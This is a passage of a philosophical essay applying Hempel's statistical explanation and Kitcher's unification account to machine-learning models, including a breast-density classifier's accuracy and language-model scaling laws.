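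Hempel required r to be close to 1, because a statistical explanation, like a deductive one, should show that the event was to be expected. He declined to set a minimum, since any figure, such as 0.8, would be arbitrary. If an urn holds 999 white balls and one black one, the law about draws from it explains why someone drew a white ball, with r = 0.999. The result of a single fair coin toss has no IS explanation, but a result of between 4,900 and 5,100 heads in 10,000 tosses does, because its probability is above 0.95.

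A statistical law also has to cover cases that never occur. Hempel's example is a four-sided die that somebody destroys before anyone throws it. The die could still have had a probability of 1/4 of landing on any given side. By this standard, the classifier's 87% on the test images only describes its results on those images. The corresponding law would be that the classifier has a probability of 0.87 of agreeing with a radiologist on any image of a certain kind, including images nobody has taken.

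### Two true laws with opposite conclusions

Statistical laws can conflict in a way that universal laws can't. In Hempel's example, 90% of people infected with the malaria parasite fall ill, while 95% of people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene do not. Jones has both the infection and the gene, so one true law makes it highly probable that he falls ill, and another that he doesn't. Whether or not he falls ill, an argument of the right form is available to explain it. *Hempel's ambiguity* (Coffa, 1974) gives a shorter version, in which most Texans are millionaires, most philosophers are not, and Jones is a Texan philosopher.

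The same can happen with the classifier. Suppose a tenth of the images come from an old scanner, and the classifier agrees with radiologists on 15% of those and 95% of the rest. Overall, it agrees on 87% (0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 95%). For an image from the old scanner, the overall rate makes agreement probable, but the rate for that scanner makes disagreement probable.

Hempel's solution was the requirement of maximal specificity. Let K be the set of statements that people accept at the time. If K places the case i in a narrower class within F, then K must also contain a law that gives G the same probability, r, in that class. (He made an exception for probabilities that follow from mathematics alone, such as the probability of 1 that an F which is G is G.) If K includes the statement that 95% of infected people with the gene stay healthy, the argument from Jones's infection fails the test and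 the argument from his gene passes. Likewise, someone who knows about the old scanner cannot use the overall 87% to explain an agreement on one of its images.

The requirement can be hard to meet. Physicists have a theory of radioactive decay on which temperature and pressure make no difference, so they can ignore both. No comparable theory lists the features of a mammogram that make no difference to a network. If K describes the image in detail but contains no law for images of that description, the requirement is not met.

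It also makes IS explanation depend on what people know, which Hempel accepted. Salmon (1974), in *Comments on 'Hempel's ambiguity' by J. Alberto Coffa*, concluded that God could not give an IS explanation of anything, because an omniscient being's explanation would be deductive.

A hospital that has the classifier's parameters is in a similar position with respect to the classifier's outputs. Hempel assumed for simplicity that K contains everything that follows logically from the statements in it. So if K contains the parameters, the pixels and the premise that links them to the output, it also contains the output, even if nobody has computed it. Statistics about outputs could explain a grade only to someone without that information, such as a customer of a closed model. Statistics could still explain the classifier's agreement with the radiologist to the hospital, because the parameters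 don't determine what the radiologist will say.

### Explaining a model's accuracy

Erasmus and colleagues propose to explain the classifier's accuracy by treating details of the training process as statistical laws and the nature of the training data as the particular facts. If the laws and facts together make accurate outputs probable, they explain the classifier's accuracy.

Páez objects that this changes the explanandum, because Hempel meant IS explanations to show that individual events were to be expected, and an accuracy rate isn't an individual event. But Hempel also described deductive-statistical explanations, which derive one statistical law from others. For example, a fair coin that has just landed heads several times still has a 1/2 probability of landing heads again, because each toss has a 1/2 probability of heads and the tosses are independent. An argument that derived the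 classifier's 0.87 from more general laws would be an explanation of the same type. So Erasmus and colleagues chose the wrong one of Hempel's models, but Hempel still thought science could explain things like accuracy.

The share of agreements on one test set is a particular fact, like the number of heads in 10,000 tosses, so it can have an inductive-statistical (IS) explanation. If the classifier has a 0.87 probability of agreeing on each image, and the images are independent, then the share on a test set of this size has about a 95% chance of falling between 86.3% and 87.7%. (The images are only roughly independent, because the full collection of 58,894 mammograms came from 39,272 women.) But this argument can't explain the 0.87 probability, which was the original aim, because that probability is one of its premises.

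Páez's more damaging objection is that Erasmus and colleagues don't say how details about training could be statistical laws. "The team trained the network on 41,479 mammograms" is a particular fact. A law would be something like "Networks of this design, trained in this way on this many mammograms, agree with the radiologists who graded them on about 87% of new images". One could test such statements by training more networks, but Erasmus and colleagues don't propose any.

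A finished model's accuracy can also have a deductive explanation that doesn't mention training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a method called Compact Proofs, which turns an account of how a network works into a proof of a lower bound on its accuracy. Suppose, in the loan example, that everyone with a debt of 5 or more would default, so the network should refuse all 660 such applicants. The earlier inequality, that their scores are at most 25 − 5 × debt, proves that it refuses them all. The network is therefore right about at least 660 of the 1,210 possible applicants, or about 55%. This proof doesn't require running the network on any applicant. Running it on all 1,210 would give the exact figure but would take a much longer proof. Researchers don't yet know how to get informative bounds this way for much larger models.

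Such a proof explains why these parameters give accurate results on these inputs, but explaining why training produced such parameters would require a generalisation about networks and their training.

### Explaining one right answer and one wrong one

Páez also denies that reliability explains a particular output. If a model that usually recognises cats labels a picture of a cat correctly, he argues, citing its high success rate only repeats what we already knew, that the model is reliable, and doesn't explain how it reached this answer.

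That is true, but the same complaint applies to Hempel's John Jones example. "Penicillin cures most streptococcal infections" doesn't explain how the drug killed the bacteria, and Hempel still counted it as explaining the recovery. So someone who knows only the success rate, and knows of no relevant narrower class, can give an argument that meets Hempel's conditions. Anyone who finds that argument empty has a reason to reject the IS account, at least as an account of what people want to know about a model.

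The IS account handles mistakes less well. Suppose the classifier disagrees with the radiologist about an image from one of the newer scanners. The probability of disagreement was 0.05 for those scanners and 0.13 for all images together. Neither is close to 1, so the account does not explain this disagreement, although people usually want an explanation most when a model has made a mistake.

Erasmus and colleagues are inconsistent on this point. When they introduce the IS account, they say that a mutated BRCA1 gene, which raises the risk of breast cancer, could not explain a patient's cancer if the probability of cancer given the mutation were lower. When they defend the indefeasibility thesis, they say that a low probability makes an explanation less good without making the event less explainable. The second claim can't be right on Hempel's account, because adding the fact that an image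 came from the old scanner lowers the probability of agreement from 0.87 to 0.15, and the premises then no longer explain an agreement.

Other philosophers, including Salmon (1971) in *Statistical Explanation*, dropped the high-probability requirement, so an explanation need not show that the event was to be expected. The urn example makes this view attractive because the same law and the same kind of draw produce both the white balls and the black one. It is odd to say that we understand only the common result.

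Railton (1978) argued that even chance events have a deductive-nomological explanation of a sort. To explain why a radon atom decayed within a minute, a physicist would deduce the probability of that event from the laws of decay, and then add that it happened by chance. The physicist deduces the probability, not the event, so the explanation works whether the probability is high or low.

Railton's account doesn't extend to the classifier's mistakes, however, because *Probability, Explanation, and Information* limits it to irreducibly chancy processes. Apart from rounding, the classifier gives the same image the same grade every time. The 13% is the share of images on which it and the radiologist disagree, not a chance of disagreement on each image, so "by chance, it disagreed" would be a false account of what the network did.

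A disagreement on one image can still be explained in two parts. The parameters and pixels entail the classifier's grade, while the radiologist's grade needs a separate explanation, such as the radiologist's training or a smudge on the film. Statistics become useful again if the image belongs to a class in which mistakes are common. Disagreement has a probability of 0.85 for images from the old scanner, so the IS account can explain it. Engineers therefore have a reason to look for such classes instead of quoting an overall error rate.

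Explaining a classifier's failure by saying that the image was hard for it is what Hempel called self-evidencing if the failure is the only evidence of the difficulty. Hempel did not think such explanations circular. He compared them to explaining a patient's skin cancer by strong ultraviolet light and an unusual sensitivity to it, when the cancer is the only sign of the sensitivity. The premise that the image was hard may be true, and someone may later find a separate test for it. Until then, the premise has little support and can't help anyone predict the classifier's next mistake.

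### The scaling laws

The best-known generalisations about how training affects performance are the scaling laws for language models. They relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of text it was trained on. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the first widely used version in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that if data and computing power are not the bottleneck, the loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076, so that doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with both quantities:

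L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^a is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss due to its limited data. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents a and b determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The team estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

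DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

An earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, had four times as many parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99. The two models took roughly the same amount of computation to train. Given the formula, we can explain why the smaller model predicts text better. Gopher's extra parameters lowered its loss by less than its smaller amount of training data raised it.

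Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues both found smooth curves but drew different conclusions from them. In 2020, Kaplan's team advised developers to use most of any extra computing power for larger models, whereas Hoffmann's team found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion.

### Are they laws in Hempel's sense?

For Hempel, a law has general form, makes no essential mention of particular objects, and supports claims about cases that have not occurred. The formula has general form, but its constants come from one family of networks trained on one company's collection of text. With those constants, it is at most a derivative law about models of that kind.

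The constants are also less certain than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) recovered much of DeepMind's data from a published graph and fitted the formula again, getting E = 1.82, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. The new constants barely change the predicted loss for models that people have built, giving 1.97 instead of 1.94 for Chinchilla itself. They change it much more for a model with unlimited parameters and data, which nobody could build, giving 1.82 instead of 1.69.

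Different data can change the constants too. *DeepSeek LLM* (2024) compared collections of text and found that with better data, developers should put a larger share of extra computing power into adding parameters. We could remove the numbers and claim only that for each architecture and type of data, some constants make the formula true. This claim refers to no particular object. It is much weaker, but it isn't empty, because five constants have to fit hundreds of models.

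Hooke's law is a good comparison for the scaling formula. Under Hooke's law, the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the distance it stretches. Engineers have to measure the constant for each spring, and the law fails if the spring is stretched too far. Most people would still call it a law and accept that it helps explain why a heavier weight stretches a given spring further. The scaling formula has the same standing if its form holds as widely, with constants that engineers have to measure for each type of model and data.

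There is good evidence that the formula supports claims about models that don't yet exist. OpenAI reported in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A mere summary of past results, like the statement about the apples in the basket, would give no reason to expect such a prediction to be accurate.

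But the formula supports such claims only under conditions that it leaves out. For example, it counts every training token equally. Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that a model can train on the same text about four times with nearly the same benefit as from new text, but that further repetition helps less and less. Counting a hundred readings of one book as a hundred books would therefore make the predicted loss far too low. The formula also applies only when training is done competently, since a badly chosen step size can ruin a model of any size.

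With these conditions and a margin of error, the scaling formula can serve as the general premise in an explanation of a language model's loss. It can't explain the breast-density classifier's 87% agreement, because its constants describe different models and a different performance measure. To find a similar curve for mammograms, a team would have to train the classifier on smaller and smaller parts of its data and measure how agreement changes.

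### From loss to particular tasks

People usually want to know whether a model can translate a contract or solve an equation, rather than what its loss is. These abilities can change suddenly even when the loss falls smoothly. Suppose a task needs 50 correct tokens in a row, and each token has the same, independent chance of being right. At 90% per token, the model completes the task 0.5% of the time. At 95% it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 61% of the time. As the chance per token improved, the success rate would stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply.

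Anyone who knew the chance per token could predict that jump, but the loss formula doesn't give that chance. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it may fall because a model improves on news reports while its algebra stays the same. Lourie, Hu and Cho, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), reviewed published results and found that performance on particular tasks closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

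A scaling law may explain why one language model has a lower loss than another without explaining why only one of them can do algebra. Explaining the difference in algebra would require a second law linking loss to algebra, and in most of the cases that Lourie and colleagues reviewed, no simple law of this kind held.

### Deriving the scaling laws from theory

If the scaling formula is like Hooke's law, we can look for a deeper law that entails it, as physicists explain the stretching of springs by the forces between atoms. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) offers a derivation. It assumes that predicting text takes many separate skills, and that the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a). In this model, the network learns the most common skills first, and each skill reduces the loss by a similar amount wherever it is needed.

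Once the network has learned n skills, the remaining loss is the sum of the frequencies of all the rarer ones, which is roughly proportional to 1/n^a. If the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its number of parameters, N, the loss due to limited size falls as 1/N^a, as in the formula. Data also limits the number of skills, because a skill has to appear a certain number of times before the network learns it. In D tokens, the k-th skill appears a number of times roughly proportional to D/k^(1+a), so n grows as D^(1/(1+a)). The loss due to limited data then falls as 1/D^b, with b = a/(1 + a).

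With DeepMind's published a of 0.34, this last equation gives a b of 0.25, which is fairly close to the team's estimate of 0.28. With the constants published by Besiroglu and colleagues, it gives 0.26, but their estimate is 0.37. If their fit is the better one, at least one of the assumptions is wrong for these models.

The derivation also leaves open the value of a, which depends on how common the skills are. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) derives a value from how networks store information. A network of width m represents each feature of a text as a list of m numbers. When it has to represent far more than m features, the lists overlap and interfere with one another. For random lists, the average squared overlap is 1/m, so the loss from interference falls as 1/m. If developers increase depth in proportion to width, the number of parameters N grows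 as m³, and the loss falls as 1/N^(1/3). This exponent, about 0.33, is very close to the 0.34 and 0.35 of the two fits.

Hempel and Oppenheim had no criterion to separate a real explanation of a law from a trivial deduction, such as deriving Kepler's laws from Kepler's and Boyle's laws together. The derivations of neural scaling laws are clearly better than that, because their premises have other testable consequences. For example, Liu and colleagues examined openly available language models and found the overlaps their account requires. But Michaud and colleagues derive nearly the same exponent for N from quite different premises, so matching the exponent alone doesn't favour either theory.

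Ayonrinde and Jaburi want research of this kind to supply laws for mechanistic interpretability. They count appealing to general laws or universal principles about neural networks as a virtue in an explanation. Of the four interpretability methods they assess, Compact Proofs does moderately well by this standard and the other three do poorly. They compare a researcher who lists a model's features with a biologist who names every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved. They don't propose any laws, but they name several research programmes that might, including one on how structure develops during training and another they call the physics of intelligence.

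Even so, they would not accept a law in place of the step-by-step account they want of how a model works. The formula for L(N, D) would therefore fail as a mechanistic explanation of Chinchilla's loss, even if it met Hempel's conditions. The account by Liu and colleagues comes closer because it derives the exponent from the way a network stores features.

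## The unificationist account and what it demands

Newton's laws explain Kepler's laws, but a conjunction of Kepler's laws and Boyle's law does not, even though it also entails them. Hempel and Oppenheim could not say why. Friedman (1974) answered in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* that Newton's laws reduce the number of facts we have to accept without explanation, and the conjunction doesn't. Philip Kitcher later rebuilt this idea around patterns of argument. In both versions, whether a derivation explains its conclusion depends on what else we can derive in the same way, so we can't tell by inspecting the derivation alone.

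### Fewer brute facts

Friedman thought the DN account left out understanding. Hempel tied explanation to expectation, but a sailor who expects a storm because the barometer is falling doesn't understand the storm. The connection is weaker still for general regularities, which don't happen at any particular time, so "expecting" gases to obey Boyle's law can only mean having grounds to believe that they do. Like Hempel, Friedman denied that science explains by relating the unfamiliar to the familiar, since most people are familiar with refrigerators without understanding why they behave as they do.

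Friedman's main example is the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a collection of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. Physicists can use those laws to derive the Boyle-Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. If the theory did nothing else, he wrote, it would merely replace one brute fact with another. But the same laws also yield Graham's law of gas diffusion, the amounts of heat needed to warm gases, Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's law of falling bodies, so five previously unexplained regularities now follow from one set of laws.

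On the unificationist account, understanding concerns our whole picture of the world. Friedman argued that science improves this understanding by leaving us with fewer puzzles, however strange the remaining ones are. This was his reply to the old objection that science explains nothing because it only replaces one puzzle with another. The basic facts of quantum mechanics, for example, can explain a great deal even though they seem unnatural to us.

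To make the idea precise, Friedman needed a way to count laws that didn't depend on how they were written, since anyone can join four laws with "and" and call the result one law, or split one law into several statements. He based the count on evidence. Two statements are independently acceptable, roughly, if we could have enough evidence for one without having enough for the other. Let K be the set of laws that scientists accept. A law is K-atomic if it can't be split into parts that are each acceptable independently of the whole. The size of a set of laws is the smallest number of K-atomic statements equivalent to it, and a law S explains its consequences if adding S to the set of its independently acceptable consequences reduces that set's size. The conjunction of the Boyle-Charles law, Graham's law, Galileo's law and Kepler's laws doesn't explain those laws by this definition, because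 adding it leaves the count unchanged.

Kitcher's *Explanation, Conjunction, and Unification* (1976) found a flaw in Friedman's definition. If a law splits into independently acceptable parts, those parts are among its independently acceptable consequences and are together equivalent to it. Adding the law to the set of those consequences therefore changes nothing, so only a K-atomic law can reduce anything. Friedman had loosened the definition so that an irrelevant extra law would not ruin a good explanation, but it still requires a single K-atomic law that entails the explanandum by itself. Many good explanations combine several laws. To explain how the pressure of a gas falls when it expands without gaining or losing heat, physicists use both the ideal gas law and the conservation of energy. We have separate evidence for each law, and neither explains the fall in pressure alone.

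### Argument patterns

Kitcher kept Friedman's aim but counted patterns of argument instead of laws. *Explanatory Unification* (Kitcher 1981) presented unification as an unofficial view of explanation that the logical empiricists had sometimes suggested alongside their official one. *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (Kitcher 1989), a long essay, gives the fullest version of the account. It argues that science advances understanding by deriving many phenomena using the same patterns of argument again and again. Several independent laws can appear in one pattern, so the objection to Friedman doesn't arise.

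An argument pattern consists of a schematic argument, filling instructions and a classification. Kitcher introduces these components with a sentence from genetics, "Organisms homozygous for the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anemia." (An allele is a variant of a gene, and a homozygous organism has two copies of the same one.) Replacing some of the non-logical words with dummy letters gives a schematic sentence, "Organisms homozygous for A develop P." A schematic argument is a sequence of such sentences. The filling instructions specify what may replace each letter, here the name of an allele for A and the name of a trait for P. The classification specifies which sentences are premises, which follow from which others, and by what rules.

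A derivation instantiates the pattern if it has the same number of lines, each line results from applying the filling instructions to the corresponding schematic sentence, and each line plays the role the classification assigns to it.

Patterns differ in stringency, meaning how tightly they restrict which arguments fit them. A pattern could be so loose that any argument fits it, or so tight that only one does. Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (2022), recalls Kitcher's example of the Aristotelian syllogism, which isn't stringent because any predicates and names can fill it. Newtonian mechanics is far more stringent, since the letters in its patterns can stand only for quantities such as masses, positions and velocities. Without a stringency requirement, two arguments could count as unified just because both have the form "If p then q; p; so q", even if they had nothing else in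 common.

### Mendel's peas

Kitcher sets out the pattern that early geneticists took from Gregor Mendel. It answers questions about how traits should turn up in a family of organisms. Here it is in slightly simplified form, with a cross between two pea plants filled in:

| Schematic sentence | Pea plants |
|---|---|
| 1. There are two alleles, A and a, and A is dominant. | The alleles are T and t, and T is dominant. |
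| 2. AA and Aa individuals have trait P, and aa individuals have trait P′. | TT and Tt plants are tall, and tt plants are short. |
| 3. The individuals in the pedigree have genotypes G1, G2, and so on. | Both parents are Tt. |
| 4. A parent passes each of its two alleles to a given offspring with probability 1/2. | (The same; there is nothing to fill in.) |
| 5. The expected distribution of genotypes among the offspring is D. | 1/4 TT, 1/2 Tt, 1/4 tt |
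| 6. The expected distribution of traits among the offspring is E. | 3/4 tall, 1/4 short |

According to the classification, lines 1 to 4 are premises, line 5 follows from lines 3 and 4 by the rules of probability, and line 6 follows from lines 2 and 5. The pattern also requires a check that the genotypes in line 3 fit the traits that the parents and other relatives show.

If the second parent is tt instead, the same steps lead to half tall and half short offspring. If we replace height with seed shape, they explain why round-seeded plants can have wrinkled-seeded offspring. Hempel would count each of these arguments as a separate DN explanation, but for Kitcher the pattern they share is what matters.

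Mendel's own cross of this kind produced 787 tall plants and 277 short ones. The derivation yields the expected proportions, not these exact counts. This fits Kitcher's view that all explanation is deductive. He treats explanations such as that of John Jones's recovery after penicillin as placeholders for deductions that nobody can yet complete. He concedes that quantum mechanics may never allow such deductions for individual events. If an electron has a 0.1 probability of tunnelling through a barrier and does so, the theory may offer the best possible account, but Kitcher denies that this would be an ideal explanation in his sense.

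Mendel's pattern fails for many traits, and Kitcher traces its successors through the twentieth century. A refined version allows for several genes and for alleles without simple dominance, but assumes that organisms inherit different genes independently. Thomas Hunt Morgan's school dropped that assumption because genes on the same chromosome tend to be inherited together. Suppose that one parent has A and B on one chromosome and a and b on its partner, and that the other parent has only a and b. The refined version predicts that AB, ab, Ab and aB will each appear in 25% of the offspring. If the linked alleles stay together 90% of the time, Morgan's version predicts 45% each for AB and ab, and 5% each for Ab and aB. A still later version derives line 2, at least in principle, from the DNA sequence and the proteins that cells make from it, and lets the probability in line 4 vary from case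 to case instead of fixing it at 1/2.

By that stage the pattern contains no general law about how genes pass from parent to offspring. Kitcher concludes that the generality of genetics may lie in its patterns instead of in a few grand equations. Hempel had to know which statements were laws before he could say which arguments were explanatory. Kitcher reverses this order, suggesting that the laws are the universal premises that occur in explanatory derivations. On this view, the formula for the loan network's scores would not have to qualify as a law in advance, but the derivations that use it would have to belong to the set that best unifies our beliefs.

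### The explanatory store

For Kitcher, a derivation is an acceptable explanation relative to K only if it belongs to the explanatory store, E(K). Here K is everything that the scientific community accepts at a time, not only its laws. To define the store, Kitcher starts with the sets of derivations that validly derive some statements in K from others. For each set, he finds the argument patterns that generate it. Anyone who uses a pattern must accept every derivation that instantiates it and whose premises belong to K, so someone who uses a pattern to explain the orbit of Mars cannot reject the same explanation for Venus. E(K) is the set of derivations whose patterns unify K best.

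The best store derives many conclusions from few, stringent patterns. These three standards can conflict. We can reach more conclusions by adding a pattern, or use one fewer pattern by loosening another to do the work of both. Kitcher doesn't say how much of one standard to give up for another, and he accepts that for some possible bodies of belief there may be "genuine indeterminacy" about how to weigh the standards and therefore about what E(K) contains. He hopes that whenever two sets of patterns have different merits, some further set will combine those merits, but he admits he doesn't know whether this is so.

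Kitcher defines stringency only for straightforward comparisons. If two patterns have matching sentences and the same classification, the one whose filling instructions allow fewer substitutions is more stringent. A pattern can also be more stringent because it spells out steps that another leaves open. These rules don't rank patterns with very different structures, but he thinks they are enough for the cases that troubled Hempel.

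Since E(K) depends on K, a community with false beliefs can have acceptable explanations with false premises. Hempel would have called these potential explanations. Kitcher calls a derivation "correct" only if it would remain in the store in the long run, if science kept developing by rational principles. He defines truth by the same ideal limit.

### Shadows and hexed salt

The flagpole and hexed salt examples showed that a derivation can satisfy Hempel's conditions without explaining anything. Kitcher tries to exclude both derivations by considering how admitting them would affect the explanatory store.

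We normally explain an object's size by how it came into being and what has happened to it since. A flagpole's explanation is short, because its makers chose a height and nothing has altered it. A mountain range or a star needs a longer explanation of the same general kind. Deriving heights from shadows would make our store of explanatory patterns worse, whether we added the new pattern to the ordinary one or replaced the ordinary one with it. Adding it would give us an extra pattern but no new conclusions, and replacing the ordinary one would leave us unable to explain the size of anything that casts no shadow.

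The same reasoning excludes the derivation of applicant A's debt from A's income and score. Borrowing and repayment account for everybody's debts, including those of people who never applied to the bank. The backward derivation also fails for some applicants, since debts of 0, 1 and 2 all give a score of −1 when the applicant has no income.

The hexed salt explanation fails because the chemist's pattern, which starts from molecular structure and the breaking of bonds, already explains why salt dissolves, whether or not it has been hexed. The magician's pattern covers only hexed salt. Using it alone would leave unhexed salt unexplained, and using both would add a pattern without explaining anything more.

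Kitcher considers cleverer versions of each example. An unlit flagpole casts no shadow, but it is disposed to cast one if lit, so someone might try to derive the size of every object from such a disposition. However, a clear pane of glass would cast a shadow only after someone had coated it, a star only if something blocked its own light, and the lining of an embryo's gut only after someone had unrolled it. The single "disposition" is therefore a long list of different dispositions joined by "or". Kitcher excludes such lists by requiring patterns to use projectable predicates, which scientists are willing to extend from observed cases to new ones. Neither the list nor "ferple", the invented word for apples in a certain basket and samples of ferric oxide, is projectable.

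This reply works, but it doesn't follow from the three standards. It relies on a prior judgement about which predicates mark real similarities, much as Hempel and Oppenheim relied on a notion of "purely qualitative" terms that they couldn't define. Kitcher takes this judgement from the language scientists already use. He lets them change it for the sake of unification, as James Clerk Maxwell did when he classed light with electromagnetic waves, but only if they can answer existing objections to the change.

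The cleverer hexing example uses the premise that the salt is hexable, meaning that a magician could cast a spell on it. All salt is hexable, so the premise excludes nothing and the argument covers as much as the chemist's. Kitcher appeals to a further principle, that idle clauses should be deleted. He concedes that such derivations are less clearly unexplanatory than the original one, and perhaps only untidy. But this principle is again an addition to the account, because including the premise about hexability loses no conclusions, requires no additional pattern and doesn't make the pattern any looser.

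### Running the planets backwards

Kitcher's treatment of the flagpole depends on the forward pattern covering more than the backward one. Eric Barnes, in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry* (1992), pointed to cases where it doesn't. Newton's laws work equally well in both directions of time. An astronomer who knows the positions, velocities and masses of the planets today can calculate where they will be in a year, and can use the same equations to calculate today's positions from next year's data.

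One pattern derives later states of the solar system from earlier ones, and another derives earlier states from later ones. Both use the same premises about masses and forces, and their filling instructions differ only in whether the state in the premises or the one in the conclusion must have the earlier date. If we treat the solar system as closed and ignore any beginning or end, each pattern yields the planets' positions at every date. The two patterns therefore tie on all three standards, yet nearly everyone thinks that today's positions help explain next year's and not the reverse.

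A defender of Kitcher can widen the comparison to the rest of science. Once an ice cube has melted, its shape can't be worked out from the puddle, so a general pattern of deriving later states from earlier ones covers melting ice as well as planets, while the backward pattern covers only the planets. This would break the tie in favour of the forward pattern. But the advantage comes from describing the puddle in everyday terms, since a complete description of its molecules would, on Newton's laws, fix the shape of the ice too. It is also odd for the direction of explanation among the planets to depend on what happens to ice. In a universe containing only planets, the forward derivation would lose its advantage, although the earlier positions would seem to explain the later ones as well as they do in ours.

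### Which unification, and how much?

James Woodward argued in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that Kitcher's standards don't distinguish between different kinds of unification. A good biological taxonomy unifies by letting us infer, once we know an animal is a bird, that it has feathers, a beak and a four-chambered heart. Mathematics can unify by giving different phenomena the same equation, as when the equation for the spread of heat along a metal bar also describes the spread of dye through water and, after a change of variables, the prices of some stock options. Newton unified phenomena by showing that the same force pulls on the moon and on a falling apple. Of these, only Newton's unification seems to explain why the phenomena occur. Classifying an animal as a bird doesn't explain why it has feathers, and the physics of heat in metal doesn't explain option prices.

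Stringency gives Kitcher part of an answer. A pattern that covers both heat and option prices must let its letters stand for almost any quantity, so it is loose. Splitting it into one pattern for heat and another for prices would make each more stringent but increase the number of patterns, and Kitcher has no rule for weighing one against the other. He has a better reply for birds. Darwin's pattern explains shared traits by descent from a common ancestor that had them, and it applies to whales and beetles as well as birds, so the store doesn't need a separate pattern that only infers traits from a classification.

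Woodward also objected that, on Kitcher's definition, only derivations in the single best store count as explanations, so any other derivation is no explanation at all, not even a poor one. That seems too harsh, since an engineer who works out where a ball will land by assuming that gravity is constant uses a less unifying theory than Newton's but surely explains something.

Kitcher has some room to reply. He distinguishes an ideal explanation from what people say when they answer a question, and he accepts an answer if it supplies part of a derivation in the store. The engineer's calculation may count as part of a better derivation. The store is also relative to what people believe, so Galileo's explanations were acceptable for his contemporaries even though Newton later gave better ones.

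A unificationist who holds that explanation comes in degrees, with the best store explaining most and other sets explaining less, needs another way to rule out the flagpole and salt counterexamples. The unificationist treatment of these cases assumed that only the most unifying store explains. Kitcher showed that a store containing the shadow pattern unifies less than ours. But if less unifying sets still explain, then the shadow explains the flagpole's height, only less well, and the magician's spell helps to explain why the salt dissolved.

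### Is unification necessary, or enough?

The most sweeping attack on the unificationist account is Gijsbers's *Why Unification Is Neither Necessary nor Sufficient for Explanation* (2007). One of its objections is that Kitcher's standards allow every fact to explain itself.

The pattern "p, therefore p" would unify everything, since it yields every statement we accept, but Kitcher can dismiss it as far too loose because p may be anything. A stricter version is "The expected distribution of traits in cross c is E; therefore the expected distribution of traits in cross c is E", with instructions that c must name a cross and E must give a distribution. These instructions are as strict as those for the last line of Mendel's pattern. The new pattern also covers more, since it applies to crosses with linked genes, where Mendel's pattern fails. Kitcher's rules for comparing stringency don't apply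 to these two patterns, because their structures differ too much, and his other two standards favour the new pattern even though it is useless.

Prohibiting premises that repeat the conclusion would not be enough, because someone could still use the premise "The distribution in cross c is E, and Boyle's law holds." Hempel and Oppenheim could not solve the same problem. Friedman's test of independent acceptability was meant to exclude such premises, and Kitcher's account has nothing that does so as directly.

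Whether explanation requires unification is a different question. Suppose physicists discovered a force that makes one rare kind of particle decay and has no other effects. Citing the force would seem to explain the decay, but we would have as many brute facts as before. Friedman would say that we had gained no understanding, as he said of a kinetic theory that yielded only the Boyle-Charles law. The example will persuade only people who already think that finding a cause is enough for an explanation, so it mainly shows how far apart the two sides are. The self-explanation problem is more serious for Kitcher, because no unificationist wants to accept its result.

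### Causes first or explanations first?

Most of these objections suggest that Kitcher's account lacks the notion of a cause. A causal theory handles each case directly, since the pole causes the shadow, the spell has no effect on the salt, and today's positions of the planets are among the causes of next year's. Kitcher accepts that causes and explanations are connected but reverses the usual order, holding that "the 'because' of causation is always derivative from the 'because' of explanation".

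Kitcher's claim that causal knowledge comes from systematising phenomena seems implausible at first, since small children know that pushing a cup makes it fall and have never systematised anything. Kitcher answers that children absorb causal beliefs from the people around them, and that those beliefs descend from earlier generations' attempts to systematise the phenomena. He calls his own story of how our remote ancestors began this process fanciful. His claim also fits poorly with cases in which people find a cause long before they can place it in a larger system, as doctors often do when a trial shows that a drug works. Kitcher would reply that anyone who designs a controlled trial already relies on a good deal of causal knowledge, and would ask where that knowledge came from.

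He also argues against starting from causes. Noble gases such as neon hardly ever form compounds, and chemists explain this by their full outer shells of electrons. Every encounter between neon and another substance has a complete causal history in which the full shell is one of countless features, and nothing in that history alone marks it as the important one. We pick it out because a general theory of bonding accounts for a huge range of reactions in terms of electron shells. If this is right, even people who explain by citing mechanisms need something like unification to identify which mechanisms are fundamental. But the argument concerns how we choose the relevant causes, and it is compatible with the view that those causes existed before we chose among them.

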